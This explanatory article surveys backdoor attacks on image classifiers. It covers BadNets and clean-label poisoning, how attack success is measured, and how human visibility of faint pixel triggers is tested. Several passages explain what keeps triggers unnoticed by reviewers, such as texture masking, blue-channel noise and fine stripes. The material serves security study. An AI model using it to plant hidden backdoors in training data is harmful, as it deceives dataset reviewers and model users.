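# Subtle pixel-pattern triggers in neural image classifiers: how they are chosen and why people do not see them

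## What a backdoor trigger is and how its effect is measured

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that classifies ordinary images correctly but gives one answer, chosen by an attacker, whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The earliest triggers were easy to see, such as a coloured square in a corner. Later ones change the pixel values so slightly that people usually overlook them. Machine-learning security researchers have studied both kinds since 2017, mostly on small public datasets of labelled images.

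A computer stores a digital image as an array of whole numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white; a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Papers throughout this literature use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, dog, frog and so on). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

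A classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns a class. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. Training runs through labelled images repeatedly, adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the outputs fit the labels. It does not check whether a label is right, or which part of the picture justifies it. If a pattern in the training images predicts the label, the weights can come to depend on that pattern.

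### The BadNets experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors of this kind in *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. They asked whether the trainer could deliver a network that passes this check but still misbehaves on demand.

Their first test used MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, and a small network that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is always dark in unaltered images, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor. Then they added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the label they wanted the network to output, and put them in the training set.

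Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, training the network to read a stamped 1 as a 5, a stamped 7 as a 2, and so on. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor. The backdoored network missed the planted answer on at most 0.09% of stamped digits. In a harder version, they trained the network to add one to every stamped digit, and it did so in more than 99% of cases. Some filters in the first layer (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger.

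The second test used 8,612 photographs containing American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, intended to make the network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. It succeeded on 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square, 94.2% with a bomb and 93.7% with a flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But the network with the bomb trigger got only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, and a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the difference. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single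 photograph shows that the attack can work on a real sign, but it is little evidence of how often it would.

In another variant, the network learned to give a random wrong answer to any sign with a yellow square, and its accuracy on such signs fell to 1.3%. The network without the backdoor, which serves as a control, also did worse on them, dropping from 90.0% to 82.0%, because the sticker covers part of the sign. So a few points of any trigger's apparent effect may come from the trigger covering part of the image.

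Finally, they took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker, a drop of 13.3 points, whereas the sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network retrained from a clean one.

### The trigger as a function

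*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines a trigger as a function T that takes an image and returns an image. In a patch trigger, T overwrites a few pixels in a small region and leaves the rest unchanged. T can also add a faint texture to the whole image or warp the image slightly. In an image-specific trigger, T computes the pixel changes separately for each image. The target class is the class that the backdoored model outputs when the trigger is present.

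Blending, for example, mixes an image x with a small fraction α of a pattern p of the same size, giving T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp. With α = 0.1, a pixel of value 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110. At this α, no pixel value can change by more than a tenth of the full range, or 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, use a stricter definition, under which T(x) must lie within a small distance of x and the model must assign T(x) to the target class with probability close to one. The first condition makes subtlety part of the definition, but it requires a choice of distance, and they concede that it is not always possible to name one under which a warp is a small change. The wider definition is more convenient because it also covers visible patterns such as a yellow square. The second condition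 means that a pattern is a trigger only relative to a particular model, so a yellow square that makes one network output "speed limit" may have no effect on another.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 0.3% means 150 of them. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10.

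Papers report the share of poisoned images using different totals. Turner and colleagues usually give the percentage of a single class, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. Their "6%" is therefore 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole training set, and the 150 images in the example would be 3% by their measure. The number of poisoned images is the safest figure to compare. When Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 stamped and relabelled images were enough to make it very effective.

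Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on images without the trigger. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of a network of the same design without a backdoor. Wu and colleagues report 93.65% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained 18-layer residual network, a common design, so a backdoored copy scoring 93% would attract no attention. Clean accuracy can drop if the network relies too heavily on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of the target class, the network misclassified all images of that class that lacked the trigger.

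The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it as the probability that f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t, where f is the model, T(x) is the image with the trigger added, y is the image's true class and t is the target class. This condition excludes images that already belong to the target class, because the model would usually assign them to that class even without the trigger.

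Counting test images that already belong to the target class inflates a trigger's measured success rate. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Even if the trigger does nothing, a network with 93.65% accuracy will put about 940 of the 1,000 target-class images in the target class. It will also misclassify about 570 of the other 9,000, and if those errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 63 land in the target class. The trigger therefore scores 10% when every test image is counted, but 0.7% (63 out of 9,000) when the target class is left out. The inflation hardly matters for a trigger that works 99% of the time, but it matters a good deal for faint triggers, where it may be unclear whether there is any effect at all. The inflation shrinks as the number of classes grows.

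Not every paper follows this convention. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers all test images. Low success rates from two papers can therefore be compared only after checking which images each paper counted.

A model with a low ASR may still misclassify triggered images, so Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Suppose that after some repair 5% of triggered images still go to the target class and 60% go to the right one. The remaining 35% go to other wrong classes, so the trigger still causes errors even though the backdoor has mostly gone.

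### Adversarial perturbations and hidden messages

A faint trigger is easily confused with an adversarial perturbation, because both are small pixel changes that produce a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that an ordinary trained network could be made to misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible change, computed by maximising the network's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still characterises them by how little the original and altered images differ.

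Someone planting a backdoor chooses a pattern before training teaches the network to respond to it, whereas someone making an adversarial perturbation searches an existing network for a weakness that nobody put there. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. The backdoor attacker can therefore choose the pattern freely, while the adversarial attacker has to use whatever weakness the search finds, usually a different one for each image.

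A universal adversarial perturbation resembles a trigger much more than most adversarial perturbations do. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's answer on most images. They used six unmodified networks and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and changed each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255. On 50,000 images not used in the search, the perturbations changed the answer for 77.8% to 93.7% of the images, depending on the network.

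A single faint pattern, added to almost any picture, can make a network misclassify it even if nobody has tampered with the network. The fooling rate differs from ASR because it counts every change of answer, whatever the new answer is. The difference is less sharp in practice, since most of the fooled images ended up in a few dominant classes, although the search for the pattern did not require this.

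A better way to tell a backdoor trigger from a universal perturbation is to try the pattern on an honestly trained network. A backdoor trigger should have no effect there beyond covering part of the image, while a universal perturbation often keeps much of its effect. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed the answer on at least 53.6% of images in each of the other five networks they tested. Some perturbations computed for other networks transferred less well, with rates down to about 39%. The distinction can blur on a network that does have a backdoor, because an ordinary adversarial search may find the planted weakness, as Abad and colleagues observed.

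Steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking data, is a third related technique. It works only if a program called a decoder can recover the hidden text intact from the altered image, whereas a trigger only has to make the classifier output the target class. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, describes one image-specific design that borrows a steganographic encoder, which takes an image and a string of text and returns a slightly altered image. The backdoored classifier learns to assign images altered in this way to the target class without ever decoding the string.

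### Relabelled and clean-label poisoning

In BadNets the stamped images had false labels. A stop sign with a yellow square went into the training set labelled "speed limit", and anyone who looked at it could see the mistake. Turner and colleagues showed that such images are easy to find. They put 100 relabelled images into CIFAR-10's 50,000, trained a separate classifier on just 1,024 trusted examples, and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 worst fits, whereas 300 images picked at random would include fewer than one on average. Making the trigger invisible does not prevent this kind of detection, because the label still doesn't match the image.

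Clean-label poisoning avoids the problem by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. Stamping alone usually fails. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class's images, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can still classify a stamped picture of a bird correctly from the beak and feathers, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

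To fix this, they made the stamped images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, altering them just enough to confuse a separate network while a person would still agree with the label. The trigger then became the easiest clue to the label. With 75 such images, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. During training, the network classified these images well with the trigger and badly without it, as expected if it was relying on the trigger.

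*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that published clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that relabel images, and reach a lower ASR. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a clean-label variety whose altered training images come from the target class and do not contain the trigger. Small changes make these images resemble triggered images only in the network's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes from the pixels. If the poisoning rate were the share of training images that carry the trigger, it would be zero for this variety, so it has to count the altered images instead.

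### Who plants triggers

Most papers assume an attacker, who might publish a poisoned dataset for others to train on, train a model for someone else as a contractor, or upload a finished model for strangers to adapt.

The published measurements, however, come from researchers who planted the triggers themselves to study them or to test defences. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a smaller study, proposes a defence and tests it on three backdoors: a corner pattern, a blended pattern that differs between training and test images, and a clean-label trigger made of fine high-frequency texture.

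Owners of models and datasets can also plant triggers to mark them as their own. A company might train its model to give a preset answer to stamped images, then query a suspected copy to see whether it gives the same answer. A dataset's publisher might stamp some of the pictures before release, then test whether someone else's model reacts to the stamp. The mechanism is the same in every case, but false alarms are a particular concern for owners because a model that reacts by coincidence would lead to a false accusation.

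### The size of a change

To call a trigger faint, we need to measure how far T(x) is from x. Four of the usual measures start from the differences between corresponding pixel values.

- L0 counts how many values changed, however much each one moved. (Some papers count pixels instead, which for a colour image can give a third of the figure.)
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, so one large change weighs more than many small ones with the same total.
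- L-infinity is the largest single change.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes in pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels, as PSNR = 10 log10(255²/MSE). A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and PSNR rises by 10 decibels for each tenfold drop in MSE.

These measures can rank the same changes differently. Take a completely black CIFAR-sized image, 3,072 numbers all equal to zero, and alter it in three ways:

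| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turned white | 3 | 765 | 442 | 255 | 30.1 dB |
| A 3 × 3 patch turned white | 27 | 6,885 | 1,325 | 255 | 20.6 dB |
| Every value raised by 4 | 3,072 | 12,288 | 222 | 4 | 36.1 dB |

The change spread evenly across the image is the largest of the three by L0 and L1 but the smallest by L2, L-infinity and PSNR. Whether a patch trigger or a diffuse one counts as smaller can therefore depend on which measure the author picks.

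How much an L2 limit lets each pixel value change also depends on image size. Turner and colleagues limited the alterations that made their clean-label images harder to recognise to an L2 of 300, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in a second version of their experiment, allowed an L2 of 2,000. Per pixel value, the two limits are nearly the same if the second applies to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet networks. Its PSNR is then about 33.9 decibels, compared with about 33.5 for an L2 of 300 spread over 3,072 numbers. Papers also differ in scale. Many divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and a change of 4 steps then appears as 0.016.

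SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images by small windows instead of single values. In each window it compares the average brightness, the contrast (how widely the values spread around that average) and the structure (whether the two images get lighter and darker in the same places). It multiplies the three comparisons and averages the result over all windows. Two identical images score 1. Brightening a whole picture slightly does not change the structure term, whereas scattered noise with the same MSE lowers it.

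LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a neural network already trained on photographs and compares their features at several layers. It adds up the squared differences between these features, using weights that its designers fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference, unlike SSIM and PSNR, where higher scores mean the images are more similar.

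## When a trigger counts as invisible to a person

Two triggers with the same PSNR can look very different to a person, and a trigger that stands out on one photograph can disappear on another. Papers nevertheless call triggers "invisible" or "imperceptible" as if the word described the pattern alone. They use it for at least four different claims:

1. People can't see the change even with the original image beside it.
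2. People can't see it when they look at the altered image alone.
3. People see it, but it looks like a natural part of the picture.
4. People miss it because nobody looks closely.

If a trigger randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by 4 in a photograph of clear sky above a gravel beach, the PSNR is 36.1 decibels in both the sky and the gravel. Next to the original, the sky looks slightly grainy, but most people would see no difference in the gravel. The difference is easier to notice when someone flips between the two versions in the same spot on the screen, because the changed pixels flicker.

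Without the original, the viewer has to know what this sky should look like. The grain may still be visible, but the viewer can easily attribute it to the camera, since ordinary photographs also contain noise. So on the sky, the trigger fails the first two claims but passes the third. As for the fourth, viewing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for one second each would take almost 14 hours, and few people would notice faint grain at that pace.

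If people can't find a change with the original beside it, they won't notice it in the altered image alone either, but the reverse does not hold. Brightening the whole beach by 4 steps leaves an ordinary picture, and only a comparison could reveal the change. The third claim has little to do with the size of the change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, used an image generator to add a red flower to photographs of dogs. Anyone can see the flower, but it looks as if it belongs there. They argue that comparison with the original is the wrong standard because nobody makes it during an attack. That is fair for a single picture, but a reviewer who found the same flower in many pictures under one label might become suspicious.

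### Why people miss small changes

Vision researchers describe visibility with a curve that relates the size of a change to how often people detect it. Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019), in *Learning to Observe*, measured such curves for 300 photographs with 120 observers. They made one object in a photograph lighter or darker, showed the original and the altered version side by side for five seconds, and asked which was the original. They defined the just-noticeable difference as the size of change at which people were right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score.

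Their curve has the form P(x) = γ + (1 − γ)f(x), where x is the size of the change, γ is the share of answers that guessing gets right, and f rises from 0 to 1 as the change grows. With γ = 0.5, the 75% point is where f reaches 0.5. When f is 0.2, observers still answer correctly 60% of the time, so people detect some changes below the just-noticeable difference, but less often. Dolhasz and colleagues also marked the altered object for their observers. Someone who doesn't know where to look usually needs a larger change to notice it.

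The threshold depends first on the brightness of the surroundings. The eye adapts to the prevailing light and responds mostly to relative differences, so the smallest noticeable change grows roughly in proportion to the background. This is Weber's law. *GreedyFool* (2020), which describes an adversarial attack built around human vision, gives a formula for the threshold in pixel steps. It takes the highest brightness I in a small window around the pixel:

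- for I up to 127, the threshold is 17(1 − √(I/127)) + 3
- for I above 127, it is 3(I − 127)/128 + 3

The visibility threshold is 20 steps on black, about 11.5 at a brightness of 32, 3 at mid-grey (127), 4.7 at 200 and 6 on white. In the brighter half of the range, it stays close to 2.4% of the background value, as Weber's law predicts. It rises on darker backgrounds partly because screens emit so little light at low pixel values that reflections from the room can hide small differences.

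The formula ranks the beach's sky and gravel in the wrong order. A sky with a brightness of 200 has a threshold of 4.7, and gravel whose brightest grains reach 150 has one of 3.5, so the gravel should hide less noise than the sky. The formula leaves out texture masking: extra variation is hard to see in an area that already varies strongly at a similar scale. Dolhasz and colleagues note that noise is much easier to notice on a plain background than on a textured one. If the gravel's pixel values typically vary by 30 steps, another 4 steps make little difference, but in a sky that varies by 1 step they make up most of the visible variation. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) applies this to adversarial perturbations by steering them into areas with high local entropy, a measure of how varied the nearby pixel values are. It also warns that perturbations strong enough to reliably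 fool hardened networks often leave visible artefacts, even though researchers tend to call them imperceptible.

Visibility also depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision researchers measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs of stripes that fit into one degree of the visual field (about the width of a little finger at arm's length). Contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the lowest contrast that people can detect, peaks at a few cycles per degree, where people can detect stripes with a contrast of 1% or less under good conditions. Sensitivity falls gradually for broader patterns and steeply for finer ones, and at around 50 or 60 cycles per degree even black and white stripes merge into grey. Stripes that raise and lower a pixel value of 200 by 4 steps have a contrast of about 4.4% on a typical screen. They are easy to see at 4 cycles per degree but can disappear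 if they are fine enough.

As patterns get finer, people stop seeing differences in colour before differences in brightness. Red and green stripes of equal brightness merge at a width at which black and white stripes are still distinct. The three colour channels also contribute unequally to brightness. With standard video weights, raising green by 4 steps raises the brightness by 2.3, while the same change in blue raises it by less than 0.5. Noise in the blue channel alone is therefore much harder to see than equally strong noise in the green channel, although both have the same PSNR.

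### Distance, zoom and display

Sensitivity depends on cycles per degree, so moving the screen or enlarging the image can make a trigger appear or disappear. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants sat 61 cm from a screen that showed pictures 15.24 cm wide, or 14.2 degrees of the visual field. The pictures were 256 pixels wide, so there were 18 pixels per degree. Stripes one pixel wide need two pixels per cycle, so they would have had 9 cycles per degree. From twice the distance, they would have had about 18, where the eye is far less sensitive.

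The same stripes on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image cover a much wider range:

| How the viewer sees the image | Pixels per degree | Cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 cm, actual size | 95 | 47 |
| Monitor with 0.25 mm pixels, at 61 cm, actual size | 43 | 21 |
| The same monitor, image enlarged 5 times | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| The same monitor, image enlarged 19 times | 2.2 | 1.1 |

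On the phone, the stripes are almost too fine for the eye to resolve, and faint ones would be invisible. Enlarging the image five times on the monitor brings the stripes close to the width the eye detects most easily. Further enlargement makes individual pixels easier to inspect but doesn't make faint stripes much easier to see.

Software and screens also affect whether people see a trigger. A thumbnail at half size averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of +4 and −4 can cancel out. Some inexpensive screens have only 64 true levels per colour and imitate the others, which can hide a change of a single step, while a high contrast setting exaggerates it. Dolhasz and colleagues controlled for such effects by using one calibrated monitor and seating everyone 65 cm away. Online studies can't do this, and a claim that a trigger is invisible is incomplete without the size at which people saw it.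 Invisibility at actual size on a phone is a much weaker claim than invisibility at five times enlargement on a good monitor.

### Forced choice and guessing

Asking people whether an image looks altered mixes up what they can see with how ready they are to say yes. A cautious person may notice a slight oddity and not report it, while a suspicious one calls every image altered and so catches every trigger. Forced-choice tests remove most of this problem. The participant sees several images, knows that exactly one is altered, and has to pick one. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time with two images and a fifth of the time with five, so results need to be compared with this chance level.

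*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) describes a test of this general kind. Fifty people recruited online looked for small perturbations designed to disturb neurons in a visual area of the brain. They saw two images in sequence, with the altered one first half the time, so favouring one position could not raise their score. Every tenth trial paired two plainly different pictures, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Participants were right 51% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

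In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked about them one at a time. The photographs were 224 pixels square, and some had adversarial noise that changed each pixel value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps. Participants had first seen examples of clean, faintly altered and strongly altered images. They mostly missed changes of 1 step, noticed changes of 4 steps more often than not, and noticed changes of 8 steps over 80% of the time. A 1-step change still cut an ordinary bird classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%.

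Because four out of five images in this survey were altered, anyone who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time. Interpreting the detection rates therefore requires comparing them with how often people called clean images altered, which Redgrave and Czajka also recorded. Each participant also saw all five versions of every photograph, and could have compared a version with an earlier one from memory. So the survey falls somewhere between the first claim and the second. It also used adversarial noise, and a trigger with the same limit on pixel changes could be easier or harder to see depending on its pattern.

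### Human tests of triggers

The best-known test of an actual trigger is in Nguyen and Tran's *WaNet* (2021), whose trigger warps the image slightly. They picked 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught 40 people how the attack works and what to look for, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated this for four older kinds of trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each.

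In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma later repeated the test with 40 people and added their own trigger, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

| Trigger | Triggered images that people took for clean | Clean images that people took for triggered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first test | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern, first test | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Stripes, first test | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
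| Reflection, first test | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp, first test | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Warp, repeat | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| Fewer colour levels, repeat | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

(The overall figure for the warp in the repeat is probably a slip, as the two rates beside it average 31.9%.)

The warp was much harder to spot than the older triggers, but it was not invisible. In the first test, people recognised 61.4% of the warped images and wrongly suspected only 17.4% of the clean ones. If they had been unable to see the warp, they would have suspected both kinds equally often. Their overall error was 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Nguyen and Tran remark that the 38.6% error on triggered images is not far from 50%, but this comparison is misleading. Only the overall error has a fixed chance level of 50%, while the error on triggered images alone depends on how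 suspicious people are. A participant who called every image genuine would be wrong on all of the triggered images and none of the clean ones.

Participants were right 72% of the time, close to the 75% that defines the just-noticeable difference in a forced choice between two images. People generally do better when they can compare two images than when they judge one alone, so the warp would probably exceed the just-noticeable difference in a forced-choice test. Nguyen and Tran also looked at which images participants could tell were warped. One showed a circular sign that was not quite round, and another showed a sign with a slightly curved edge. These flaws are easy to see because people know what shape a traffic sign should have, whereas the same warp might go unnoticed on a dog or a cloud.

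People did no better than chance at spotting the trigger that reduces colour levels. By default, it cuts each colour channel from 256 levels to 32. Rounding alone then moves a pixel value by up to 4 steps, and dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, can move it further. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people noticed adversarial noise limited to 4 steps more often than not, so the largest change in any pixel doesn't determine visibility by itself. The difference in results may come partly from the pictures, which were traffic signs in one test and larger photographs of birds in the other.

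In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot a trigger added inside an image generator that produces extra training pictures. The trigger alters the generator's internal description of an image before the generator turns it into pixels. For each of three datasets, they put together 200 groups of five images, one with the trigger and four without. They told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick out the triggered images. The fooling rate, which is the share of groups in which people picked the wrong image, was 80.78% on a subset of CIFAR-10, 80.43% on a subset of ImageNet and 79.45% on photographs of cars. Guessing would give 80%.

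Fooling rates from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable. A rate of 50% would mean perfect concealment in Nguyen and Tran's test, where participants judged single images, but in Xiang and colleagues' test it would mean that participants often found the trigger.

### What a result at chance can show

Xiang and colleagues call their result "statistically indistinguishable" from guessing, but they report no statistical test or margin of error. A rough calculation supports their claim. If all 20 people judged all 200 groups, there were 4,000 answers per dataset, and the published percentages are consistent with that total. If those answers were independent, guessing would give a fooling rate between 78.8% and 81.2% about 95% of the time, and all three results fall in this range.

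Such a test could miss a low rate of detection. Suppose people recognise the trigger in a share d of the groups and guess in the rest. The fooling rate is then 80% × (1 − d). If d were 5%, the fooling rate would be 76%, which the test would have distinguished from guessing. If d were 1%, it would be 79.2%, which looks the same as guessing. This calculation also understates the margin of error, because answers from the same person or about the same group of images are not independent.

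Recognising 1% of the poisoned images can be enough to expose an attack. In a dataset with 300 poisoned images, that is three images, and a reviewer who finds one may then check the rest. The average fooling rate can also hide a participant who is unusually good at spotting triggers. If 19 participants guessed and the twentieth found the trigger in 35% of the groups, the overall fooling rate would be 79.25%, still within the range for guessing. Publishing the results for each person and each group would show whether this had happened.

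A second weakness is that Xiang and colleagues tested only their own trigger. People may score at chance because the trigger is invisible, because the images are too small, or because they have stopped trying. Nguyen and Tran's test rules out the last two explanations, since their participants spotted the patch and the stripes almost every time. Xiang and colleagues could have made the same check by adding some groups with a faint but visible trigger. The 2022 perturbation study's trials with two plainly different pictures are a weaker safeguard, because they show that people were paying attention but not that they were looking for fine detail.

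The result also applies only to the second claim, that people can't pick out the altered image when they have no original to compare it with. In one respect, the trigger was easier to find in the test than it would be in practice, because the participants knew that one image in five carried it. A reviewer of a real dataset would face far fewer poisoned images and might not expect any. If the participants could not find the trigger, a casual reviewer is unlikely to. The result may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because generated pictures contain artefacts of their own, which Xiang and colleagues say make triggers harder to identify.

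### Whether an unnoticed change can affect people

Veerabadran and colleagues instead tested whether small adversarial perturbations, noticed or not, push people's choices in the same direction as a network's. In their fourth experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. One version had been perturbed to move neural networks towards "cat" and the other to move them towards "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck.

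With changes of at most 2 steps per pixel value, people's choices agreed with the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations agreed with them 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew as the perturbations got stronger, up to the maximum of 16 steps. A preference for the cleaner image can't explain the effect, because people's answers about the same pair of images depended on the question they were asked.

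Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, support this result. In one, people chose between two versions of a cat photograph, one of which networks scored as more cat-like than the other, though the perturbation might simply have sharpened or blurred the picture. The other experiment compared a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same size and statistics but no longer lines up with the picture. The original perturbation distorted the picture more visibly than its mirror image, but a separate check indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. Across all strengths, the bias was between 3 and 7 percentage points in these three experiments.

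Veerabadran and colleagues' results make it plausible that changes people don't notice can still influence them, but the researchers did not measure whether participants noticed the perturbations and do not claim that the perturbations were undetectable. Redgrave and Czajka found that people are poor at noticing changes of 1 or 2 steps, but they tested different people on different pictures, shown one at a time. To settle the question, the same participants would have to do both tasks with the same images, first choosing the more cat-like version and then trying to pick out the altered one.

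The practical effect is also small. The changes swayed participants only because the two options were almost equally good or, in the case of the omelette, equally absurd. When participants had to name the object in a single picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. A faint trigger is therefore unlikely to make a reviewer mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to triggers. An adversarial perturbation contains features that trained networks already associate with a class, and people may respond to some of the same features. Only the backdoored network links an arbitrary pattern of stripes to the target class, so there is no reason to expect the stripes to make a person think of that class. Triggers optimised against a trained network, such as the one by Xiang and colleagues, are more like adversarial perturbations and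 would be the natural ones to test on people.

### When the measures disagree

Human tests are slow and expensive, so most papers report numerical measures instead, even though these can rank the same changes differently. On a 32 by 32 colour image, compare a 3 by 3 patch whose 27 values all change by 200 with a pattern that changes all 3,072 values by 4:

| Measure | Patch | Spread pattern | Which one counts as smaller |
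|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 27 | 3,072 | Patch |
| L1 | 5,400 | 12,288 | Patch |
| L2 | 1,039 | 222 | Spread pattern |
| L-infinity | 200 | 4 | Spread pattern |
| PSNR | 22.7 dB | 36.1 dB | Spread pattern |

The patch has a mean squared error of 27 × 200² / 3,072 = 351.6, about 22 times the spread pattern's 16.

To a person, the patch is clearly the larger change. A jump of 200 steps is ten times the highest threshold in the *GreedyFool* formula, and people would see it on almost any background. The spread pattern is larger under L1 because L1 adds up all its small changes, most of which may be too weak to see. No 3 by 3 patch could be as large under L1, since even a change from black to white totals only 27 × 255 = 6,885.

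L1 isn't always the worse guide, however. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) compares two kinds of adversarial perturbation, one concentrated on the main object in the picture and one spread evenly. Its authors judged informally, by eye, that both became visible once the average change per pixel (an L1 measure) exceeded about 15 steps. The L-infinity thresholds were far apart, at about 100 steps for the concentrated kind and 15 for the even one. Both thresholds are much higher than Redgrave and Czajka's survey would suggest. A limit on L1 can't be a general rule either, because the patch in the table has an average change of only 1.8 steps and is still obvious.

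None of these measures depends on how the changes are arranged. The spread pattern could brighten the whole image by 4, which hardly anyone would notice without the original. It could form alternating stripes one pixel wide, which are visible at some sizes and not at others. Or it could brighten the left half by 4 and darken the right half by 4, creating an 8-step edge that would show up in a clear sky. All three have the same values for every measure in the table.

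Warps cause the opposite problem. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by half a pixel, the pixels along it can change by about 128 steps. The L-infinity distance is then very large, although people may not notice that anything has moved. This is why Abad and colleagues struggled to name a distance below which a warp counts as small.

SSIM comes closer to human vision than PSNR in one respect, because it accounts for texture. Without its brightness comparison, which hardly matters here, the SSIM score for a window is (2c + K) / (v + w + K). In this formula, v and w are the variances of the pixel values before and after the change, c is the covariance between the two versions, and K is a constant, usually about 58.5, that keeps the ratio stable in flat areas. Random noise of ±4 adds 16 to the variance and leaves the covariance equal to v. The score is then 60.5 / 76.5 = 0.79 for a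 sky with a variance of 1, and 1,858.5 / 1,874.5 = 0.99 for gravel with a variance of 900. PSNR is 36.1 decibels in both cases, so it does not reflect this masking effect.

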